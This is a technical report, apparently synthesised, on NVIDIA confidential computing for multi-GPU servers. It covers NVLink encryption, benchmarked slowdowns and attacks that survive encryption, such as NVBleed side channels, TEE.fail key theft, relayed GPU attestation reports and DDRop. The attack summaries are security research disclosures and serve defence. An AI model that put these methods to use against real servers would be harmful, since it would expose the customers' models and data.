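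In practice, neither function is available in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid report that the mode blocks NVSwitch multicast on Blackwell. CUDA programs set up in-switch summing through the same group of multicast commands, so blocking them should disable summing too, leaving the GPUs to do the additions themselves. For example, SGLang, a program for serving language models, can use a single kernel that combines an all-reduce with the normalisation step after it. The standard version of this kernel depends on multicast, but the model ran normally when Asad and Grunseid switched to a version that doesn't.

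The extra traffic is easy to estimate. For an all-reduce with summing in the switch, each of N GPUs is responsible for 1/N of the array. The switch collects that part from every GPU and returns the sum to the responsible one, which sends it out once for the switch to copy to the rest. Each GPU therefore sends its own S bytes once, plus S/N bytes of finished sums:

(N + 1)/N × S bytes

For the earlier 140 GB of gradients and eight GPUs, this comes to 157.5 GB per GPU, compared with 245 GB in a ring. Summing in the switch saves 36 per cent here and 49 per cent with 72 GPUs, close to the maximum of 50 per cent that NVIDIA claims for Rubin. A customer who turns on encryption loses this saving, and the encryption itself may also take time.

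Encryption may not be the only reason for the restriction. NVIDIA also lists the multicast commands as unsupported in Protected PCIe mode on Hopper, where the switch has plaintext and could copy or add the data. NVIDIA gives no reason, but the restriction may be a software limit that carried over to Blackwell. The missing multicast is therefore only weak evidence that Blackwell's switches have no keys.

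### Racks with 72 GPUs

Extending NVLink encryption from eight GPUs to a rack of 72 requires more keys, since 72 GPUs form 2,556 pairs, and also a way for separate computers to verify each other. In an eight-GPU server, one confidential VM controls every GPU. A rack has 18 compute trays, each a separate computer with its own operating system, so the software on each tray has to verify that the other trays and their GPUs are genuine before exchanging data with them. The switch trays also run their own software, and the NVOS flaws described earlier show that an attacker might gain control of it.

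In January 2026, NVIDIA announced a rack-scale mode for Vera Rubin, which it describes as a single security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. VentureBeat went further, reporting that the rack "encrypts every bus". Neither account explains whether the NVSwitches decrypt traffic. If they do, the switches belong inside the trust boundary, and customers will need to attest them as they do with Protected PCIe. Otherwise, customers will presumably lose in-switch summing in confidential mode.

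The hardware has arrived before the documentation for this mode. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would begin selling Rubin systems in the second half of the year, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro as in full-scale production. But on 21 October, Super Protocol (2026), which sells confidential computing services, still listed the Vera Rubin rack and the eight-GPU Rubin servers as "expected". A customer could therefore receive a Rubin rack before they can use the protection NVIDIA advertises for it.

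Sources conflict on whether the Blackwell racks support confidential computing. Supermicro's *Secure AI* markets both the GB300 rack and the eight-GPU B300 server as supporting confidential VMs and containers. NVIDIA's list of hardware for confidential containers includes the B200 and B300 servers but not the GB200 or GB300 racks. Super Protocol lists both racks as "expected", and only for a different mode, Confidential Bare Metal. Supermicro may be describing what the hardware is meant to support rather than what customers can turn on.

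NVIDIA announced Confidential Bare Metal for existing Grace Blackwell systems on 21 October 2026. The customer rents whole machines and runs the host operating system as well as the AI software. According to NVIDIA, the trust boundary includes the customer's host software and administrators but excludes the owner of the infrastructure. Super Protocol notes that customers will have to build and secure the host software themselves. This suits an AI company with a large engineering team better than a hospital that wants to rent a protected model briefly.

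The Blackwell racks may get this mode instead of confidential VMs because of their CPU. Grace uses Arm's Neoverse V2 cores, which lack CCA, Arm's technology for confidential VMs. Combining an Arm CPU with a Blackwell GPU does not seem to cause the limit by itself. A reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* stated that the lack of confidential computing was specific to the GB10, a small chip for desktop machines. It is unclear whether Confidential Bare Metal encrypts all NVLink traffic in a Blackwell rack.

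### Other makers' accelerator links

UALink, an open standard from a group of companies that includes AMD, connects accelerators through switches, as NVLink does. Its first specification, from April 2025, includes an optional security feature, UALinkSec, that encrypts and authenticates traffic. A given product may not include it, just as PCIe's IDE has been slow to arrive in GPU servers. VentureBeat contrasts AMD's emphasis on open standards in its Helios rack with NVIDIA's emphasis on confidential computing, but that contrast does not establish whether Helios encrypts its links.

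It is unclear how much AMD, Google and AWS have published about encryption on Infinity Fabric, the TPU interconnect and NeuronLink, respectively, but the layout of each network shows which chips could see the data. In AMD's eight-GPU MI300X servers, each GPU connects directly to the other seven, so there is no switch to trust. Google's TPUs connect to their neighbours in a grid, and data for a distant chip passes through others on the way. Encrypting each link separately would leave the data in plaintext inside those intermediate chips, though in a rented group of TPUs the same customer would normally be using all of them.

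Google and AWS also differ from NVIDIA in that they run the data centres that house the accelerators they design. A customer using an NVIDIA GPU can trust the chip maker without trusting the cloud provider, but a TPU customer has to trust Google in both roles. Link encryption could still protect traffic from a technician with a tap, but it could not give the customer an independent party to vouch for the hardware.

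### Traffic that leaves the server

NVLink encryption protects only traffic that travels over NVLink. A training job that uses two eight-GPU servers has to send gradients between them through their network cards, and this can expose the same information that the encrypted NVLinks protect.

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model trains on two DGX B200 servers, with a copy on every GPU. The GPUs in each server add up their gradients over NVLink, which leaves each GPU with one eighth of the server's subtotal, or 17.5 GB. Each GPU then exchanges its part with a GPU in the other server, and both add the two parts together. Each server sends 140 GB per step over its eight network cards. An eavesdropper who recorded network traffic in both directions could add the subtotals to obtain the complete gradients. With the starting weights and training settings as well, they could follow the model's updates,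 as Checkmate does for backups.

Because a network card cannot read GPU memory directly in confidential mode, the data takes a longer route.

1. The GPU encrypts the gradients and places them in a bounce buffer in host memory.
2. The confidential VM decrypts them in its private memory.
3. Software in the VM encrypts them again for the network, and the network card sends them.
4. The VM on the other server decrypts them, then encrypts them for its own GPU.
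5. The second GPU decrypts them.

NVIDIA's GPU software encrypts traffic between each VM and its GPU, but the customer is responsible for encrypting step 3. Gu and colleagues note that confidential VMs commonly protect network traffic with TLS, which also secures websites. However, PyTorch's distributed training functions and NCCL do not encrypt their messages by default. If the customer adds no encryption, the VM passes plaintext to the network card through shared memory, where the hypervisor can read it before it reaches the cable. An encrypted tunnel between the two VMs would prevent this.

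Some network cards can encrypt traffic in hardware, which takes work off the CPU. This protects data on the cable but exposes plaintext to the card, which a confidential VM normally treats as untrusted. The BlueField flaw described earlier, which let someone with local access change a card's configuration, shows why that caution makes sense.

Services that process prompts on one group of GPUs and generate answers on another have to move the KV cache, which contains information about the user's whole conversation, between the groups. If both groups are in one B200 server, the cache can cross encrypted NVLink. If they are in different servers, the same problem arises, because the cache has to go through both VMs. Asad and Grunseid expect this to make such services harder to build in confidential mode, but they did not test one.

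TDISP could eventually shorten the route by restoring direct transfers between the GPU and a trusted network card. However, Asad and Grunseid write that the required hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system in June 2026.

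## How much performance does link encryption cost?

On Blackwell servers, well-tuned inference loses a few per cent of its throughput in confidential mode, and training on eight GPUs loses 10 per cent or more. Software that doesn't suit the mode can lose a third. Customers cannot turn on link encryption alone, so the tests compare an ordinary VM with a confidential one, and the losses also include the overhead of bounce buffers and of encrypting the VM's memory.

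Asad and Grunseid tested one host with two Intel Xeon CPUs and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with confidential mode on and off, using the same GPUs, disks and model files in both modes. They did not test security. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company.

Asad and Grunseid found that arithmetic inside the GPU ran at almost full speed. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) of Phala, another confidential-computing company, similarly report that large matrix multiplications on a B300 ran at 99.8 per cent of normal speed. Asad and Grunseid attribute the performance loss to a delay for every command that the CPU sends to the GPU and to slower traffic over encrypted NVLink.

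### The delay for each command

On a single GPU, launching a kernel took 3.45 microseconds (µs) in normal mode and 15.7 µs in confidential mode, about 12 µs longer. A language model sends many such commands every time it generates a token, so Asad and Grunseid estimate the delay as

added time per step = number of commands × 12 µs

They checked this with Qwen3.5-9B, running in vLLM with eight requests at a time. Confidential mode reduced throughput from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step produces eight tokens, so the time per step rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds (ms), an increase of 2.28 ms. With about 185 commands per step, the formula gives an increase of 2.2 ms.

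The formula closely matches that result but is less accurate on Asad and Grunseid's own synthetic test. A small program that imitated a language model sent 181 commands per step, which the formula predicted would add 2.2 ms, but the measured increase was 3.7 ms. With all eight GPUs in one confidential VM, the added time per command also rose to about 31 µs. They therefore treat 12 µs as a minimum.

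CUDA Graphs remove most of this delay by starting many kernels with a single command. When the synthetic program recorded the whole step as one graph, confidential mode added only 0.09 ms. vLLM still sends about 185 commands because it normally splits its graph at every attention layer.

### Waiting for small copies

Serving software usually prepares the next step while the GPU is working on the current one. At the end of each step, the CPU copies the new tokens, which take up only a few bytes, from the GPU. In normal mode the CPU starts the copy and carries on with other work, but in confidential mode it has to wait until the copy finishes, which may leave the GPU idle.

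This effect reduced performance more than any other that Asad and Grunseid found on a single GPU. With the standard version of SGLang, Qwen3-8B lost 34 to 39 per cent of its throughput. At 64 simultaneous requests, GPU utilisation fell from 74 to 57 per cent. The GPU also used less power, because it was idle more often.

The remedy is to let a separate CPU thread wait for the copy. With this and other patches, Qwen2.5-72B lost less than 1 per cent of its performance at up to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2 per cent and the worst was 6.5 per cent.

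Yin and Wang also attribute the slowdown to small copies, but not to commands, since launching kernels on their B300 took no longer in confidential mode. In a profiling run, 1,138 small copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds that vLLM lost. Each copy took about 1,389 µs, compared with 32 µs in normal mode. Turning off vLLM's attempt to overlap steps raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, which recovered 57 per cent of the loss.

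Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, side with Asad and Grunseid on this point. They work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference, and measured a kernel launch on a B300 at 7.4 µs in normal mode and 26 µs in confidential mode. The disagreement matters for the 185-command calculation because waiting for copies could have caused some of the 2.28 ms. Asad and Grunseid later describe the vLLM result as typical of software without the copying patch.

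Speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together, adds exchanges between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26 per cent to about 70 per cent. Speculative decoding normally speeds up a model, but it may therefore be a poor choice in confidential mode.

### Large copies over PCIe

Asad and Grunseid report two speeds for large copies from the CPU to a GPU in confidential mode, and do not explain the difference. One test reached about 10 GB/s, but another part of the paper gives 3.5 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s in normal mode. Yin and Wang measured 11.3 GB/s on a B300, and Verma and Drean measured between 4 and 11 GB/s, so 10 GB/s is a reasonable figure for favourable conditions.

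At that speed, one GPU's 17.5 GB share of the 70-billion-parameter model would take 1.75 seconds to load, compared with 0.34 seconds at 51.6 GB/s. At 3.5 GB/s it would take five seconds. This delay occurs only when the service loads the weights.

Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, however many threads a program uses. Yin and Wang got around this limit by running several processes, each with its own session on the GPU, and reached 34 GB/s. They used the same idea to cut the loading time of GPT-OSS-120B from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds. Confidential mode was on in both cases, so the 34-fold difference shows only how much a better loader helps, although Yin and Wang call it a slowdown from confidential computing.

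Slow copies are a bigger problem for a service that keeps part of its KV cache in host memory. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, the service had to restore 1.1 GiB of cache before it could answer. The wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 ms in confidential mode, then fell to 413 ms when they turned off overlapping steps.

### The slowdown on NVLink

Asad and Grunseid measured NVLink on four B200s.

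| Test | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Reads by compute units | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| NCCL all-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| NCCL all-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay for a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The changes in the table are calculated from the measured speeds. Asad and Grunseid report a 10 per cent loss for both NCCL operations, which does not match their measurements. The totals in the first two rows also exceed what four GPUs could send at once. They are probably sums over the 12 possible sender-receiver pairs, which would make the first total 764 GB/s per pair.

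These losses are larger than some descriptions of Blackwell suggest. A reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* predicted that performance would not degrade.

Encryption may explain only part of the slowdown. Verma and Drean ran the same kind of test on eight H200s, which send plaintext over NVLink even in confidential mode. Large transfers kept 94 per cent of their normal speed, compared with 89 per cent on Blackwell. Small exchanges took 9 to 13 µs longer on the H200s and 10 to 15 µs longer on Blackwell. Since the delay on small exchanges is nearly the same without NVLink encryption, most of it must come from something else. Verma and Drean suspect the GPU's firmware.

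When the 70-billion-parameter model processes a 1,000-token prompt on eight GPUs, each GPU sends about 4.6 GB, which takes 5.1 ms at Blackwell's nominal 900 GB/s. If confidential mode reduces bandwidth by 16 per cent, the transfers take about 1 ms longer. The arithmetic requires 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, which take 17.5 ms if each GPU performs 10¹⁵ per second. If the transfers and arithmetic don't overlap, confidential mode makes processing the prompt about 4 per cent slower.

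Generating a single token moves only 4.6 MB per GPU, so bandwidth hardly matters. But it requires 160 all-reduces, and an extra 10 µs for each would add 1.6 ms. For comparison, reading each GPU's 17.5 GB of weights from memory takes about 2.2 ms at a nominal 8 TB/s. By this estimate, a lone user could wait more than 50% longer for each token, while a busy server would spread the delay over many users.

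Measurements differ on whether this happens in practice. Verma and Drean served Kimi K2.6 through vLLM on eight B300s and found that encryption increased the time per token by 118 per cent with one user, and by 49 per cent with 32 users and long prompts. Asad and Grunseid found no performance loss with a single request to MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, but they used patched software and a custom all-reduce, which may avoid most of the fixed delay.

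### Results by workload

The table shows the loss of throughput that Asad and Grunseid measured.

| Workload | Loss |
|---|---|
| One GPU, unpatched, overlapping steps (Qwen3-8B) | 34 to 39% |
| One GPU, steps not overlapped in either mode (Nemotron-3-Super-120B) | 1.7 to 2.8% |
| Four GPUs, tuned (MiniMax-M2.7) | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, tuned (MiniMax-M2.7) | 2.8 to 3.6% |
| Eight GPUs, tuned, answers of only 256 tokens (MiniMax-M2.7) | 14% |
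| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10 to 12% |

The results for four and eight GPUs are the most reliable, because Asad and Grunseid ran each test five times per mode, with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. Most of their other results come from single runs, which vary by about 2 percentage points. Encryption reduces performance more when answers are short, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt, and the resulting delay is a larger share of the total time.

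Asad and Grunseid report a training overhead of 10 to 13 per cent. The upper figure is the increase in step time. Steps took 11 to 13 per cent longer, which lowered throughput by 10 to 12 per cent. A training run that normally lasts 30 days would take three to four days more. Their range excludes a test with 8-bit numbers, in which each step took 24 per cent longer.

They attribute the whole training loss to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Verma and Drean's results make that doubtful. When they fine-tuned all of a model's weights, throughput fell by 21 per cent on eight B300s and by 18 per cent on eight H200s, although NVLink traffic on the H200s was not encrypted. With LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, throughput fell by about 30 per cent on the B300s and about 32 per cent on the H200s. LoRA involves less arithmetic per step, so fixed delays make up a larger share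 of the time. The two servers trained different models, and each result comes from one run per mode.

### How the division of the model changes the cost

Tensor parallelism should lose the most performance from slower NVLink, because its all-reduces carry more data as prompts get longer. With data parallelism, each GPU computes attention for its own requests, so that step needs no all-reduce. Expert parallelism still sends activations between GPUs, but only to the experts that each token uses.

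Asad and Grunseid tested two large mixture-of-experts models with prompts of increasing length and 256-token answers. They ran MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, with its attention layers divided between pairs of GPUs. They ran Qwen3.5-397B on eight GPUs, with data parallelism for attention and expert parallelism for the rest.

| Prompt length | Loss with tensor parallelism | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
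| About 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| About 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| About 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| About 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

The answers stayed the same length, so with longer prompts, prompt processing took up more of the first model's time, and its encrypted all-reduces are largest in that phase. In the second model, longer prompts mainly added arithmetic inside each GPU, and fixed delays mattered less.

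The comparison would be stronger if both tests had used the same model and number of GPUs. The rising loss also depends on the settings. Asad and Grunseid ran these tests with the overlapping of steps and some uses of CUDA Graphs turned off. When they turned both on and ran MiniMax-M2.7 with tensor parallelism across eight GPUs, they found no measurable loss with a 32,768-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer.

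The evidence is better for dividing a model among fewer GPUs. MiniMax-M2.7 lost half as much throughput on four GPUs as on eight, and four GPUs delivered 94 per cent as many tokens per second as eight. Verma and Drean found the same tendency with Kimi K2.6. For a single request, four GPUs kept 59 per cent of their normal speed and eight kept 46 per cent. With 128 requests, the figures were 73 and 68 per cent.

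On newer servers, a customer may be able to rent only the GPUs they need instead of all eight. Yin and Wang started two confidential VMs with two GPUs each on one B300 server. They measured 510 GB/s between the two GPUs of a VM, but did not measure the speed in normal mode.

### Results from the H100 and NVIDIA

Tests on a single GPU cannot measure NVLink overhead, but they are a useful check on the rest of the overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports that throughput dropped by 17.7 per cent for Mistral-7B and 21.1 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B, as a percentage of the lower throughput in confidential mode. As a percentage of throughput in normal mode, the measure used in the other studies, the drops are 15.0 and 17.5 per cent.

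The larger model also reached its limit sooner in confidential mode, where its throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests, compared with 40 in normal mode. An operator who measured the loss only on a lightly loaded server might therefore buy too few GPUs. Wang and colleagues at Mozilla's Anonym did not profile the system, so their results do not show how much of the loss came from encrypted PCIe traffic.

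NVIDIA claims that confidential inference reaches up to 98 per cent of normal performance. In its test of Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server, performance fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent. The average loss was 4.9 per cent for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 2.8 per cent for prompts of 8,192. Only two of the 14 results reached 98 per cent, so the claimed figure applies to favourable cases. The overall range is close to what Asad and Grunseid found with tuned software.

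### The reported 61 per cent slowdown

*Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, a gentic.news article labelled as AI-generated, reports a much larger slowdown of 61 per cent and attributes it to the loss of NVSwitch multicast in Blackwell's confidential mode. The article credits a GitHub ticket that came from the cloud company Verda and was publicised by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The figure is unverified without the ticket's details, because the article does not describe the test or specify whether the 61 per cent refers to throughput or delay.

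The model was Qwen3.5-397B running in SGLang. NVIDIA tested the same combination and measured a loss of at most 7.5 per cent, but used a patched version of SGLang. Verma and Drean explain that without the patch, SGLang falls back to slower, separate operations when multicast is missing. The 61 per cent figure might therefore come from unpatched software, which would contradict the claim in the article that the slowdown is permanent.

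Patches cannot remove the slowdown from losing in-switch summing, and NVIDIA's comparison may understate it. The normal-mode test may not have used in-switch summing, because NVIDIA ran it without SGLang's option for symmetric memory, a buffer arrangement that NVIDIA lists as a requirement for one way of using multicast in NCCL. But according to NVIDIA's NCCL guide, in-switch summing is on by default where the hardware supports it, so the test may have used it anyway. Repeating the test with in-switch summing on and then off would separate the slowdown from losing it from the slowdown caused by encryption.

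## What can an attacker still learn or fake when the links are encrypted?

Encryption hides what the processors send each other, but not when they send it or how much. It also protects data only between the two ends of a link. An attacker can therefore study traffic patterns or attack one of the ends.

### Timing and counters on NVLink

In NVBleed, Zhang and colleagues studied traffic patterns as well as working out part of NVLink's packet format. They used a DGX-1 with eight P100 GPUs and Google Cloud servers with V100s, both from generations without NVLink encryption. The attacks never read the data on the links, so encrypting it would not be enough to stop them.

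Researchers found two leaks. The first comes from contention. A spy program repeatedly copies 256 bytes between two GPUs and times each copy, which takes longer when another program is using the same link. Even four bytes of other traffic could make a copy take over 10 per cent longer.

The second leak comes from performance counters, which record how much data each GPU sends and receives over NVLink. Some counters cover only a program's own traffic, but others include every program's. An attacker who reads the second kind learns the size, direction and timing of another program's transfers.

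Two programs that are not allowed to communicate can also use contention as a signal. The attacker needs a sending program that already has access to the secret. This program creates traffic for a 1 and none for a 0, while the receiver times its own copies. On the V100s, this covert channel reached 70.59 kbit/s with an error rate of 4.78 per cent. At that speed, a 256-bit key would take less than 4 milliseconds to send, but one GPU's 17.5 GB share of the 70-billion-parameter model would take 23 days.

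Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a program without its cooperation, using recordings of 18 known programs (ten neural networks and eight molecular simulations). With timing alone, the F1 score was 96.8 per cent on two V100 GPUs and 73.4 per cent on eight. F1 penalises both missed and false identifications, and a perfect classifier scores 100 per cent.

They then tried to identify which of 50 cartoon characters a victim was rendering in Blender, a 3D graphics program. The best score was 91.56 per cent when the spy and victim shared a virtual machine (VM), and 88.57 per cent when each had a separate VM with two GPUs. In the separate-VM test, a link connected one of the spy's GPUs to one of the victim's, but the victim's data did not travel over it. The counters on the spy's GPU still changed in step with the victim's traffic, and it remains unclear why.

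The test across VMs was easier than a real attack, because Zhang and colleagues rented one Google Cloud server with four GPUs and created both VMs inside it. A real attacker would have to get a VM on the victim's physical server. The attacker would also need access to the counters, which NVIDIA's drivers have been able to restrict since 2019, so Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker installs an older driver in their own VM.

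NVBleed picks the most likely program from a list the attacker recorded in advance. It recovers no weights, gradients or prompts, and Zhang and colleagues left finding the settings of a network's layers to future work.

### Which leaks survive confidential mode

NVIDIA disables performance counters in full confidential mode, which should remove the leak that the cross-VM test relied on. If the GPU itself enforces this, installing an old driver would not help an attacker.

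Contention is harder to remove than the counters. Zhang and colleagues could still identify the Blender character with a score above 83 per cent when they estimated the traffic from timing alone. They also point out that blocking precise clocks would inconvenience honest users, and that a spy could build a substitute clock.

Keeping other customers off the links is the best protection against contention. Protected PCIe does this by giving one customer all eight GPUs and the whole NVLink network. In the single-GPU mode, NVIDIA allows several confidential VMs on one server, but a VM with one GPU has no traffic between GPUs to observe. The VMs may still compete for PCIe bandwidth, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier attacks that used congestion on PCIe.

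The harder case is a server that several multi-GPU VMs share, such as the B300 on which Yin and Wang ran two confidential VMs with two GPUs each. The VMs' traffic passes through the same NVSwitches. Each GPU has its own links to the switches, so there should be less contention than on older machines, where GPUs connected directly to each other, but Zhang and colleagues did not test NVSwitch.

Confidential mode also does not separate programs inside the same VM, so a customer who runs an untrusted plug-in next to a private model could still be vulnerable to the timing attack.

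### What a language model's traffic reveals

The server's operator may be able to see more than another customer, because a tap or a switch's traffic counters could measure the encrypted traffic directly. The earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model suggests how much this could reveal.

With tensor parallelism over eight GPUs in a ring, a 1,000-token prompt causes 160 all-reduces, and each GPU sends about 28.7 MB in each one. An observer who knows the model's design can divide that amount by the 28.7 KB sent per token to get the prompt's length. When the model answers a single user, each new token causes another 160 small all-reduces, so the observer can get the answer's length by counting the sets of 160.

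An observer who does not know the design could infer from the 160 exchanges that the model probably has 80 layers, and estimate its width from the data sent per token. But the observer cannot learn the weights of an ordinary model like this one from the pattern, because models of the same shape send the same amount of data per token whatever their weights are.

Mixture-of-experts models may leak more, because the amount of data sent to each GPU depends partly on the text. An observer might use this to distinguish subjects or languages. On a busy server, many users' tokens travel together, which would blur all of these signals.

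The model's operator could pad transfers with meaningless data so that they look alike. Padding every one-token step to the size of a 1,000-token prompt would send 1,000 times as much data, which is impractical. Rounding each transfer up to the next power of two would at most double the traffic, but an observer could still learn the approximate length.

### Stealing the key that vouches for the CPU

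Attacking an endpoint can reveal far more than traffic patterns. The clearest example is *TEE.fail*, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed in October 2025. They put an interposer between a server's CPU and one of its DDR5 memory modules, using second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

A confidential VM's memory is encrypted on this bus, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who has seen the ciphertext for a known value can recognise that value later at the same address without decrypting it.

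Chuang and colleagues used this to attack the program that signs attestation data on Intel servers. In the common signature scheme ECDSA, a signature contains two numbers, r and s. The signer calculates s from a fingerprint h of the message, the private key x and a fresh secret number k:

s = (h + r·x)/k (mod n)

The number n is public. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

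x = (s·k − h)/r (mod n)

The signing software processes k a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to pick an entry from a small table. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries. Chuang and colleagues matched the entries to their ciphertexts, then worked out k from the ciphertexts that crossed the bus during a single signature.

The interposer could observe only one memory channel, so the attack also used a modified operating system to place the relevant data there and force it out of the CPU's caches. The attack therefore requires both physical access and control of the host's software, which a hostile cloud operator has.

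The stolen key belonged to a machine that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date. Chuang and colleagues used it to approve their own signing keys, which let them produce valid reports about confidential VMs that did not exist. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential VM, but they do not report extracting AMD's attestation key.

### Borrowing a genuine GPU report

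Chuang and colleagues defeated NVIDIA's attestation without stealing a key from a GPU. They attacked dstack, Phala's software for running programs in Intel confidential VMs, and used a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. A programming notebook application and a language model chat application then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any hardware protection.

The table shows how this kind of attack could capture a model's weights. The attacker has two machines. Machine A is unprotected, and machine B has a genuine GPU in confidential mode.

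| Step | From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | Machine A | A fresh random number and a request for reports on the CPU and GPU |
| 2 | Machine A | Machine B | The same random number and a request for a GPU report |
| 3 | Machine B | Machine A | A genuine report, signed by B's GPU and containing the random number |
| 4 | Machine A | Customer | B's GPU report, and a forged CPU report that contains A's public key |
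| 5 | Customer | Machine A | The key to the encrypted weights, which only A can read |

Both signatures are valid, and the random number shows that the GPU report is new. But the GPU report proves only that a genuine GPU somewhere answered the request. The customer learns from the CPU report which VM should receive the weights, and that report is false.

This attack does not break AES-GCM. Machine B's link encryption works, but none of the customer's data goes there. On machine A, the GPU runs in ordinary mode, so the attacker can read the weights in host memory or on the PCIe link. The attacker also receives the key to the weight file, so they don't have to rebuild the model from recorded packets, as the Hermes attack did.

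### Tying the GPU report to the VM

In an honest system, the confidential VM knows which GPU it shares session keys with, and can pass that GPU's report to the customer.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) proposes placing the GPU's report inside the signed CPU report, so that replacing the GPU's report on its way to the customer would invalidate the CPU's signature. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential VMs, also combines CPU and GPU evidence in one report for each machine. NVIDIA says its attestation service checks the GPU's report together with measurements from the CPU.

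These designs help only while the CPU's key is secret. An attacker who has stolen the key can put a borrowed GPU report inside a forged CPU report and sign the combined report. Intel explains in its attestation guide that a GPU is not a complete protected environment by itself, and that the CPU supplies the evidence needed to trust the GPU.

A customer could reduce the risk by using the GPUs' identity certificates to keep a list of approved CPU-GPU pairs. An attacker would then need a key from a listed CPU and a report from the GPU paired with it, rather than from any two machines bought second-hand.

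The connection between the customer and the server also needs protection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to an encrypted connection. None prevented a relay attack, in which a client verifies a genuine server but sends its data to a malicious one. Adding a GPU report to the evidence would not by itself prevent the attack.

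### Dropping writes and rerouting memory

PCIe encryption uses message counters to detect replayed data, but the memory encryption on these servers has no equivalent. Both ends of a link can count messages in order, but a CPU reads and writes memory in any order, so each block of memory would need its own counter. 1 TB of memory has about 15.6 billion 64-byte blocks, so eight-byte counters would take up 125 GB. The CPU would also have to protect the counters from tampering. Chuang and colleagues explain that vendors weakened the encryption to increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

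De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited this gap in *DDRop*. Their interposer drops selected memory writes, so the CPU later reads old data that still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, they switched a confidential VM into debug mode and forged attestation reports. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the interposer costs less than $200, and the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited. The attacker again needs brief physical access to the server and control of its software.

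Some attacks require no added hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack by ETH Zurich researchers on the network inside AMD's processors. Malicious host firmware leaves the network's routing settings unlocked, then changes them so that AMD's security processor never properly sets up the table that protects confidential VMs. The host can then read and change a VM's memory or forge its attestation reports. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents a related attack that redirects the security processor's reads and writes from memory to a device the attacker controls.

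These demonstrations targeted CPUs and their VMs, but they also matter for the links because a confidential VM's memory contains the session keys for its GPU and the weights it is about to send. A host that can read this memory could use the keys to decrypt PCIe traffic, though copying the weights from memory would usually be easier.

### What the vendors promise

In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. It said the research applied to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation. Both companies also told the DDRop researchers that the attack was outside their threat models. By contrast, AMD treated the software-only Fabricked attack as a vulnerability and published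 firmware updates.

Chuang and colleagues accept that the vendors had excluded physical attacks, but argue that many services use confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. They advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider. Intel told them it could not fix the memory encryption on current CPUs with a microcode update, so the researchers expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

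The argument matters especially for GPU customers because NVIDIA claims that its confidential mode should defeat interposers on the memory bus. NVIDIA may have meant the GPU's own memory, or assumed that the CPU's memory encryption would hold. Either way, the combined system cannot offer more physical protection than the CPU it depends on.

### Guards, seals and known locations

Physical security makes these attacks much harder in a large data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's sites. Someone would have to bring in the equipment, install it on the right server and remove it, probably with help from other staff. The attack itself takes about 15 minutes, according to the review, so the protection depends on keeping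 people away from the server.

Guarding the customer's server is not enough to prevent forged attestation reports, because an attacker can produce them anywhere. An attacker could buy a server with a suitable Xeon CPU, extract its key at home and pass it off as a machine in a guarded data centre. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes this weakness as a blind spot of confidential VMs, whose attestation certifies what code is running but not where.

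Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the machine's location, or accepting only specific CPUs known to be in secure places. Ritual's review compares several ways of doing this.

| Method | Who or what vouches for the machine | Status at the time of the review |
|---|---|---|
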